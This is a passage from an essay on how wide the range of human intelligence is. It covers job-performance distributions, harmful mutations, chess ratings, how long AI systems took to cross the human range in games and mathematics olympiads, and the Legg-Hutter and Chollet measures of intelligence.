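In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis extended this kind of evidence to other occupations, using 198 samples with 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For each sample, they tested whether a bell curve or a power law fitted the data better. Under a power law, each time the number of papers doubles, the number of people with at least that many falls by the same factor. If 400 people have at least 10 papers and 100 have at least 20, then about 25 will have at least 40.

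The bell curve greatly underestimated how many people would be more than three standard deviations above average:

| Group | People | Level reached | Expected from a bell curve | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural researchers | 25,006 | 10 or more papers in leading journals | 35 | 460 |
| Grammy nominees | 3,313 | More than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 |
| Members of the US House of Representatives | 8,976 | More than 13 terms | 13 | 173 |

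The power law fitted better in all 54 academic fields and all 42 samples of entertainers, and in 31 of the 42 samples of politicians.

The bell curve was unlikely to fit best in these comparisons. The agricultural researchers averaged 1.91 papers with a standard deviation of 2.54, so a bell curve would give more than a fifth of them a negative number of papers. The sample also left out everyone who had published nothing in the leading journals. A power law could fit better than the bell curve here and still be the wrong description, because Shockley's multiplied factors also produce a long tail.

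Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, objected that the extreme skew may come from the performance measures. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before it can be used to draw conclusions about how job performance is distributed, including that it must reflect what workers do and combine several kinds of behaviour. Grammy nominations depend on voters' judgement, and a long career in Congress depends partly on having a safe seat.

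O'Boyle and Aguinis had similar doubts about supervisors' ratings, which they excluded because firms often tell supervisors to follow a bell curve, or adjust the ratings until they fit one. Each side suspects that the other's data gets its shape from the method of measurement. The dispute resembles the one over IQ scores, whose bell shape is not evidence of how ability is distributed.

### What harmful mutations explain

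As Grace's rocket cars illustrated, the similarity of human brains doesn't show that the range of intelligence between them is easy to cross. She and AI Impacts also argue from biology that people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard the human brain was to improve.

Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection slowly removes them because people who carry more of them have fewer children on average. The average number each person carries settles where selection removes mutations as fast as they arise. Suppose each person is born with one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and each such mutation reduces a person's expected number of children by 1 per cent. In a standard model, people will carry 100 of these mutations on average, with a standard deviation of √100, or 10. About 95 per cent of people will have between 80 and 120, and those with fewer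 will tend to be more able.

This calculation uses only the rate of new mutations and the strength of selection. It doesn't include how hard it is to design a better brain, so the resulting differences between people aren't evidence of how hard that is. As AI Impacts puts it, breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. In Grace's extreme example, a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's, but an AI that has reached the level of a dead person is not about to reach the level of a living one.

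Grace allows that the human range would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent person. AI Impacts suggests other evidence that would help. For example, if people became much more intelligent when their brains used more energy, that would suggest that adding resources to a mind greatly improves its performance.

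The argument explains why people differ at all, but not by how much. That depends on how much each mutation reduces ability, which the model doesn't specify.

### Alexander's explanations

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, had found Yudkowsky's line convincing until he saw AI Impacts' evidence on how slowly machines had crossed the human range in games such as chess. In 2017 he considered several ways to reconcile the line with this evidence. He accepted that mutations could explain why people differ, but not why these differences would be large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

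Another possibility is that brains are built for purposes other than chess. Catching a ball requires complicated calculations that people do without effort, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, which manages only a few operations a second. Perhaps weak chess players use a slow imitation of a chess computer, while masters have found a way to use much more of the brain's power. If so, chess exaggerates the differences between brains.

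Driving seems to contradict this explanation. It relies on recognising objects and steering around them, which brains should be well suited to. Yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers, so Alexander concluded that the human range was wide in driving too.

Alexander also considered that machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than a person but copes less well with ice or an animal on the road. A machine's average performance could then stay within the human range for years, even if that range was narrow. He thought this was partly true, but was surprised that such different strengths and weaknesses so often averaged out to a human level.

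His last explanation is that people are far enough above other animals to leave room for enormous differences between people. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far above the chimpanzee, but the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is five times as large. On this scale, as on the one in his earlier *Superintelligence FAQ*, an AI that improved at a steady rate would spend most of its time within the human range.

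These scores are invented, and Alexander looked for real measurements that might support them. EQ was inconclusive because comparing differences gives the opposite answer to comparing ratios. He then turned to brain volume, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, compared with 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. He judged the gap between the largest and smallest human brains to be about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. On his figures, the human gap is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres against at least 550. Brain volume is also a poor guide to intelligence. It correlates with IQ at only about 0.24, so the man with the smallest brain need not be the least able. Alexander anticipated this objection, arguing that most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without shrinking it, so volume would understate the differences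 in ability.

He compares human intelligence to the size of whales. The difference in weight between two blue whales can be greater than the difference between an elephant and a bacterium. Great size evolved quickly in a niche where it was useful, and human intelligence may have done the same. But the comparison works only for differences in weight, not ratios. An elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as a bacterium, while one adult blue whale is rarely twice as heavy as another.

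### Hsu's 100 standard deviations

Alexander also cites the physicist Stephen Hsu, who calculated that genetic engineering could in principle create people 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Alexander puts this at an IQ of about 1,000, though at 15 points per standard deviation it would be 1,600.

A simple model shows how such a large number can arise. If 10,000 places in the genome have equal effects, and each has a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common, the number of helpful versions a person has is like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. A person with all 10,000 helpful versions would be 5,000 above average, which is 100 standard deviations.

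The arithmetic is sound, but the model assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far beyond any combination that has ever existed. Genes that help in ordinary combinations might interfere with one another, or their combined effect might reach a limit. An IQ of 1,600 also has no meaning as a rank, because no population could be large enough to contain such a person.

Hsu's figure made it more believable to Alexander that evolution had lifted people very far above chimpanzees, which would leave room for a wide human range. But it also supports Yudkowsky's view that there is a lot of room above Einstein, because IQ scores from 40 to 160 cover only 8 standard deviations, while Hsu's figure implies that people 100 standard deviations above average are possible.

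### Adding ratings or multiplying odds

Chess offers a more precise measure than invented scores. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised a system that rates players by their results against one another. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. The expected score of player A against player B is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Dividing A's expected score by B's gives odds of 10^(difference/400) to 1. Only differences matter, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

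| Difference in rating | Stronger player's expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 316 to 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.99999 | 100,000 to 1 |

AI Impacts puts the human range at about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, which it calls conservative. The 2,000-point difference is five steps of 400, each of which multiplies the odds by 10, so the odds in the champion's favor are 100,000 to 1. This figure comes from assuming that odds multiply along a chain of players, each rated 400 points above the last. Nobody has observed such odds by pairing champions with beginners.

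People debating the width of the human range have drawn opposite conclusions from such ratings. One side holds that the median person is much nearer the bottom than the top at chess, mathematics, writing, programming and many other things. As a rough illustration, if the weakest chess player is rated 0, the median player 1,000 and Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, 2,850, then the median player is favored over the weakest by 316 to 1, and Carlsen is favored over the median player by about 42,000 to 1. In terms of odds, the upper gap therefore looks 133 times as large as the lower one.

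The other side answers that we should add ratings, which puts Carlsen 1,850 points above the median player and the median player 1,000 points above the weakest. Two steps of 1,000 points up from the median would reach 3,000, which is higher than Carlsen's rating. The gap between Carlsen and the median player is therefore less than twice the gap that is supposedly 133 times smaller.

This is a good reason to draw the line in rating points, because rating differences, unlike odds, add up like lengths. The median player is still nearer the bottom of that line, but the upper gap is less than twice the lower one. The line continues past Carlsen to the strongest chess programs, which are rated roughly 3,600, although their ratings aren't strictly comparable with people's. The starting point is less certain, because the median person doesn't play chess and would need some practice before a rating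 would be meaningful.

Even rating points depend on what counts as a contest. A player with a 100-point advantage wins 64 per cent of games if there are no draws. The same player wins a best-of-three match 70 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 151 points. If we rated players by matches instead of games, the gaps between their ratings would grow by about half, although nobody's play had changed. More luck in a game narrows the gaps.

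### Scores from right and wrong answers

Some intelligence tests produce scores in much the same way as Elo ratings, with test questions in place of opponents. They use a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.72, whatever the question. The W scores of the Woodcock-Johnson battery use a version of this scale. An average ten-year-old scores 500, and every 10 extra points triple the odds. If one person has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, someone who scores 10 points higher has a 75 per cent chance.

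Such scores are better than IQ for measuring how far apart people are. They can place children and adults on one scale instead of ranking each person against others of the same age, and they aren't adjusted to fit a bell curve. If the model fits the data, the difference between two people is also the same whichever questions they answer.

But the model doesn't establish whether equal differences in score are equal differences in ability. If we replace ability with A = e^ability and difficulty with D = e^difficulty, the formula becomes A/(A + D). Every prediction stays the same, but equal ratios of A, rather than equal differences, have the same effect on the odds. We can't use the test data to determine which version describes the ability itself, so we still have to choose between adding and multiplying.

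Louis Thurstone tried to find a true zero for intelligence in *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928). He had placed children of different ages on a common scale and found that older groups had higher average scores and more variation. He reasoned that people can't differ if they have no intelligence, so he extended the trend down to the level where the variation disappeared. That level corresponded to an age close to birth.

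With a true zero, we could say how many times as intelligent one person is as another. If the standard deviation were always a seventh of the average, for example, people three standard deviations above average would be 2.5 times as intelligent as people three below. But Thurstone assumed a bell curve at each age and extrapolated to find his zero. Variation can also disappear without the quantity being zero. The number of eyes people have, for example, hardly varies because nearly everyone has two.

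### Ability, practice and motivation

AI Impacts acknowledges that large gaps in performance may come from learning, from traits other than mental ability, or from several abilities that aren't closely related. Practice alone can produce a large gap. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who could initially repeat about 7 digits after hearing them once. After about 20 months of practice, in which he learned to group digits into running times and other familiar numbers, he could repeat 79. He could still repeat only about six letters, so a tenfold improvement on one task had left his general memory largely unchanged.

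The commenter cnq7 made a similar point on Slate Star Codex. An adult does vastly better than a newborn at Raven's matrices because the adult has learned to see edges as shapes and shapes as patterns, though the newborn's brain may be as good or better. The commenter suspected that Einstein likewise had a few more layers of learned concepts than ordinary people, not much faster processing. But the ability to form these concepts could vary between people, so intelligence may still explain part of the difference.

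Learning speed on an unfamiliar task is a fairer comparison, because nobody has practised it. In a 1960s experiment, subjects had to learn to pick the odd one out of several objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the fastest human group 138. The gap between the children and the fastest human group was 622 trials, slightly larger than the 550 between the children and the chimpanzees. But this is only one task, and the human figures compare groups, not the least and most able adults.

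We can roughly estimate how much of a gap in output is associated with g by assuming that the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, and that workers two standard deviations above average in output produce ten times as much as those two below average. If the logarithm of output correlates with g at 0.5, close to the older estimates for job performance, workers two standard deviations above average in g would typically produce about 3.2 (√10) times as much as those two below average. At a correlation of 0.3, they would produce about twice as much. The rest of the tenfold gap would come from practice, motivation, narrower abilities and luck.

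People's performance on complex work varies widely, and much of that variation is compatible with modest differences in g. The factors of two and three measure how much work people produce, not how much g they have. They also can't be compared with the distance from people down to chimpanzees, because chimpanzees produce none of this work.

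## How long machines took to cross the human range

In many games, machines started level with beginners and ended above the champions, so their progress offers another way to judge how far apart people are. If the human range is narrow, meaning that little extra effort separates the least able adult from the most able, machines should have crossed it quickly. Grace (2015) applied this test to chess in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* and found that programs spent about four decades beating better and better players.

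The time a crossing takes is only a rough measure of distance. As Bostrom's formula implies, a crossing also takes longer if improvements are hard to find or few people are looking for them.

### Games, photographs and eye disease

AI Impacts first estimated that machines took about 40 years to cross the human range in chess and checkers and 25 in Go. It later dated each task separately and added new tasks. The poker dates below come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

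| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: rated about 800, a beginner's level | 2006: rated 2902, higher than any person | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987: better than beginners | 2017: beat the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| Checkers | About 1956: beat novices | 1994: drew six games with the champion | About 38 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998: beat new players | 2018: beat a strong professional | About 20 |
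| Limit poker | 1997: better than average | 2015: practically unbeatable | 18 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996: just below specialists | 2016: level with specialists | 20 |
| Recognising photographs | 2012: level with untrained people | 2015: level with a trained person | 3 |

The chess figure grew from 40 years to 49 because AI Impacts changed both the start and the end of the period. Its first estimate began with programs rated 1300. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) begins with a program rated about 800, a figure from a chart with no stated source. It ends in 2006 rather than 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't show that a program deserves the higher rating. Programs improved about as fast above the human range as within it, gaining an average of 43 points a year up to 2006 and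 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best was rated 3558.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the end of the crossing at 2017 because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, that May. In October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. The evidence for checkers is weaker. The program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with cancer, and it never beat him. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) calls its data somewhat unreliable.

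*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends the crossing with a win over a professional who had finished about 13th on that year's world circuit, which is short of the top of the human range. The starting date is based on Korzekwa's private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

Machines can take years to cross even a small part of the human range, as they did in detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* puts the time at about ten years, although the dates it gives are 20 years apart. A 1996 program found 88 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for the average specialist, but it correctly cleared only 84 per cent of healthy patients, compared with 95 per cent for specialists. By 2016 a Google program found 97.5 per cent of cases and cleared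 93.4 per cent of healthy patients.

Machines crossed the human range fastest in recognising photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) used two human benchmarks. The lower was 81 per cent, the median score of five people who had five guesses at what each picture showed. The upper was 94.9 per cent, scored by one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Programs had passed the lower benchmark by 2012, with 84.7 per cent, and the upper by 2015, with 95.5 per cent. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead measures how long programs took to go from twice the human error rate to half of it, which was four years. Both periods may be too short, because nobody trains for years to sort photographs the way people train for chess, and the ablest people might do much better than one practised volunteer.

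Yudkowsky's line implies that a machine should spend most of its time below the village idiot and very little between him and Einstein. Progress in recognizing photographs fits this pattern, since programs took at least 14 years to reach the untrained human level and 3 more to reach the trained one. Chess fits badly, because the first complete program already played like a beginner and crossing the rest of the human range took 49 years. But its programmers had supplied the rules and a method for comparing moves, neither of which a chimpanzee could learn. The dates for chess omit most of the stretch from mouse to village idiot, so they can't show whether that stretch is longer than the human range.

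### Narrow programs and general ones

Each of these programs did only one thing. Grace argued in 2015 that an AI with many such skills would probably not cross the human range much faster. Suppose ten skills each take 10 years to cross the range, and one enters it each year. Their average then takes 19 years to cross.

She also gave a reason why a general AI might be quicker. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled in power. To estimate the equivalent for people, she used a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, so a brain twice the normal size would be about 7 standard deviations above average. A person with that brain should be about 2 standard deviations above average in intelligence, which she thought might be worth 300 rating points. Gaining the 2,000 points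 from beginner to champion would take a chess program 33 to 67 doublings, but would take only about 7 for something that improved with size as brains do.

Grace called these correlations problematic. The average correlation in Pietschnig's meta-analysis was 0.24, which would lower the estimated gain to about 250 points. More importantly, nobody has a brain seven standard deviations larger than average, so the estimate extends a weak trend far beyond the data.

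One of her readers raised a different objection, that chess ratings mix general ability with training. If champions differ from beginners mostly in training, the decades programs took to get from beginner to champion level may be weak evidence about the range of general intelligence. The reader suggested comparing AI systems that have had the same amount of training on the task, or none. Something like this is possible with language models, because their developers first train them to predict text of every kind, and the same model can then attempt essays, programming and mathematics.

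### Language models at the mathematics olympiad

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a benchmark of problems from American high-school competitions. No language model they tested solved more than 7 per cent of it. A computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95 per cent, on a sample of the problems, in 2024. Models went from far below the student to above the medallist in about three years.

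Developers then turned to the olympiad itself, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth 7 points.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 (silver level) | Two mathematicians, using the contest's rules |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 (gold level) | The contest's own graders |
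| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | 35 (gold level) | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | The organisers, by Xiaohongshu's account |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 | AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude |

The 2024 system took two to three days to produce its four solutions, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), while students have nine hours in total. It combined a language model with specialised software for checking proofs. Both 2025 models worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit. They scored exactly the minimum for gold, but five students had full marks that year.

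In July 2026 Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, announced that its AI model had achieved a perfect score at the maths Olympiad. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported this as the first perfect score by an AI. Huawei claimed the same result. Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) reports that both companies received the problems after the students had finished, and that Xiaohongshu said nobody had helped its model. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) treats both scores as officially graded, but distinguishes them from the other four scores. Those came from tests that an investor, Deedy Das, arranged himself, using AI agents as graders.

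The two companies didn't publish enough to show how much computing power their systems used or how many attempts they made, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). Seven of the 666 students also got full marks, so the models tied with the best students. The test can't measure ability beyond its maximum score, and the best professional mathematicians are well beyond olympiad level.

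Language models took about five years to go from failing at school competitions to getting full marks at the olympiad. That is a tenth of the time machines took in chess, but still years rather than weeks.

### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 an X user wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "I underestimated this distance", and attributed the mistake partly to youthful idealism.

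He also defended himself, writing that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, and that he had won when his peers offered a clear bet against him on the subject. He presumably meant his bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about how soon an AI could win gold at the olympiad.

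The bet is good evidence that Yudkowsky foresaw rapid progress in mathematics better than Christiano did. It doesn't show that he was right about how quickly AI would cross the human range, because an AI could reach gold-medal level early and still have taken years to get there from the level of an ordinary adult.

The 7 per cent is less helpful than it looks, because most of the 75 years passed on computers far weaker than today's. The comparison therefore reflects the growth of hardware as well as the distance between minds. The crossing also wasn't over when he wrote, and the result depends on where we put the village idiot. One reader of his original essay had suggested that GPT-2 (2019) was at roughly the chimp's level and GPT-4 (2023) above the village idiot's. By those dates, the step from chimp to village idiot took at most four years, and the step from village idiot to Einstein had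 lasted three and a half by the autumn of 2026, unless today's best models already count as Einsteins. The original line would have led us to expect the second step to take a few months at most. But other readers denied that GPT-4 had reached the village idiot's level, because it couldn't do most of what a village idiot uses his brain for, such as planning how to move a body through complicated surroundings.

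### Four replies

Some people thought that Yudkowsky had conceded too much, because they had always taken the chart to be about how much room there is above Einstein, which the speed of recent progress doesn't affect. Yudkowsky answered that he had conceded only a point about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. So a mistake about the time wouldn't mean that he was wrong about the room above Einstein. Chess programs gained 656 points after passing every human player, which shows that there is room above people in at least one game.

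Another reply focused on how developers build language models. These models learn from text people wrote, and the internet contains a vast amount of ordinary writing but very little by geniuses. The models should therefore improve quickly to an ordinary human level and then slow down, even if the human range is narrow for other kinds of AI.

Progress since then hasn't slowed in the way this reply predicts. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the time a skilled person needs for them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. METR later lowered its recent values by up to 20 per cent, and the UK AI Security Institute, using a stricter standard of success, put the doubling time at about four months. Both rates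 are faster than the long-run one. Developers now train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models can improve without the work of geniuses to imitate.

In another version of the reply, its defenders argue that a single training run takes a model from random output to roughly human ability within months, while each later advance needs new ideas from researchers. METR's trend combines many models and years of research, so the two sides are timing different things and the trend doesn't contradict this argument.

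A third group accepted that the crossing was slow but thought that models' enormous knowledge was compensating for weak reasoning. Adding knowledge improves performance gradually, so AI could move slowly through the human range even if a small improvement in reasoning separated an ordinary person from a genius. Supporters point out that people learn from far fewer examples than programs do. Someone who plays 1,000 games of chess or Go improves much more than a program that starts from nothing and plays 1,000. But developers have had little reason to reduce the number of games a program needs, because it can easily play millions against itself.

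The olympiad results count somewhat against this explanation. The problems are new each year, so remembering solutions isn't enough. A model could still be relying on a huge stock of problem-solving methods, but the best students rely on one too. If knowing many methods is a large part of reasoning well, the distinction between knowledge and intelligence becomes harder to draw, as one supporter of the explanation admitted.

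The last reply was that current models aren't yet general enough to count. In 2025 they could outperform the least able professionals at most parts of many jobs but often couldn't do the whole job unsupervised. On this view, no AI has reached the village idiot's level, and the crossing hasn't begun. Progress in 2026 makes this view harder to maintain. By May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though most of METR's tasks involve programming. Even if the reply is correct, it means only that the original line's prediction hasn't been tested yet.

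### Hours, weeks or years

People who agreed that AI would cross the human range fast often meant very different speeds. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky defined a fast increase in ability as one that took weeks or hours instead of years or decades. Scott Alexander imagined an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. But in the 2025 discussion, one person said that even another ten years between the village idiot and Einstein would look almost like a vertical line.

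They were comparing the crossing with different things. Ten years is very short next to the millions of years that separate people from their ape ancestors. But in 2008 Yudkowsky was thinking of one AI that improved itself, while the crossing times for games and mathematics measure progress that human researchers made over many systems. AI Impacts notes that past rates are a poorer guide to a self-improving AI.

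Alexander explained why it matters whether AI takes weeks or years to cross the human range. If the crossing is slow, there will probably be many systems of similar ability, and people can adjust them until they cooperate. If it takes a month, the first system to cross could be far ahead of the others before anyone has had time to correct its faults.

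## One number for any agent, and the case that it must be arbitrary

How long machines took to reach champion level at chess is a fact only about chess. To measure a machine's overall intelligence, someone has to decide which tasks count and how much weight to give each. Legg and Hutter tried to do this without reference to human interests. They counted every task that a computer could set and took the weights from the theory of computation.

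### Reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

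In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The agent earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a number of tosses and change its guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every such environment, weighted and added up:

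Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including ones that involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
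- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

Which agent earns the larger total reward can depend on when counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how much early rewards matter.

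### Why simple environments count more

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Equal weights also couldn't rank agents, because the No Free Lunch theorem shows that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when every possible problem counts equally. Some critics concluded from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because their weights are unequal. The reply is correct, but the ranking then depends heavily on the choice of weights.

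They based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests treat 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer simple explanations to do better on average, so they gave simple environments more weight.

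The length of the shortest program that produces something measures its simplicity. A short program can print a trillion zeros, but most long, irregular strings of digits need a program about as long as the string. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, because a bit has two possible values, so an environment that needs 10 more bits than another counts 1/1,024 as much.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a justification. Even if the razor is good advice for choosing between explanations, it may not follow that success in simple environments should count for more. The complexity of the human body, for example, doesn't make a doctor's skill any less a sign of intelligence.

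### Which agents rank highest

Legg and Hutter ranked several simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. A program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation ranks higher, because it can exploit regularities in nearly every environment. It ranks higher still if it also remembers its previous actions, and higher again if it plans two steps ahead.

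Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, ranks below even the simplest of these learning programs. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so perfect play would add almost nothing to the total. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

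Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank. The human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they thought some learning programs might do about as well as people or better. We therefore can't yet use the measure to decide whether a person is more intelligent than a given program, which is the kind of comparison it was meant to allow.

We can't compute the value exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for something. We could try every shorter program, but some would run forever, and no procedure can always identify those in advance. We may find a shorter program than the best one so far, but we can't always prove that no shorter one exists.

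An approximate test could run an agent in a large random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) proposed a way to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Another option is to replace program length with a measure that is computable because it also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test already did this for letter series. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. People's results looked reasonable, but the test only involves completing patterns, not acting in an environment that responds.

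### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on program length, which depends on the language the program is written in. Suppose agent A scores 1.0 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while agent B scores 0.3 and 1.0. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 1 and 2 bits long, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. On a second machine, the lengths are swapped, and so are the weights.

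| Weights of the two environments | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40 | A |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.075 + 0.50 = 0.575 | B |

If A and B do equally well in all other environments, the choice of machine alone determines which is more intelligent.

Program length is usually considered a nearly objective measure of complexity, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other. Changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translating program. Ten extra bits barely change the length of a million-bit program, but they divide the weight of any program by 1,024. So if changing machines lengthens some programs and not others, the ranking of agents can change.

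Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, gave an extreme example of this problem. They described an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to no reward at all. They then gave this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight and divided the rest among all environments in the usual proportions. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that happens to take the right first action scores above 0.999, and one that takes the wrong action scores below 0.001.

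AIXI has the highest possible score under the usual weights, but it scores close to zero if its usual first move is the wrong one. Other weights can put almost any program close to the top, even one that does nothing, by giving most of the weight to an environment that punishes every departure from what that program does. Hutter had helped to invent the measure, but he and Leike concluded that it is "entirely subjective".

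The result doesn't show that ordinary reference machines give absurd rankings. The machines in the proof are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. To exclude them, however, we need a definition of a natural machine, and three attempts to provide one have run into trouble:

- Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They expected a change from one simple machine to another to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they didn't prove it.
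- Hutter had also suggested requiring a short translating program between the chosen machine and a standard one. This only moves the problem to the choice of standard. It may not exclude rigged weights either, since dividing all the usual weights by 1,000 is equivalent to making every program only about ten bits longer.
- Markus Müller tried to weight the machines themselves by how easily they imitate one another, but no stable set of such weights exists.

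### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet thought that any measure of intelligence must depend on human choices. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he also objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a program almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or training it on enough examples. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

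Each task contributes the following to a system's score, averaged over the ways its training could go:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The value is how much we care about the task, and the skill is the level the system reaches. Priors are the useful knowledge the system has before training, and experience is the useful new information it receives during training. Chollet measures both relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program the system would still have to work out, given what it knew at the start and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. The system's intelligence is the average contribution over all tasks in a chosen range.

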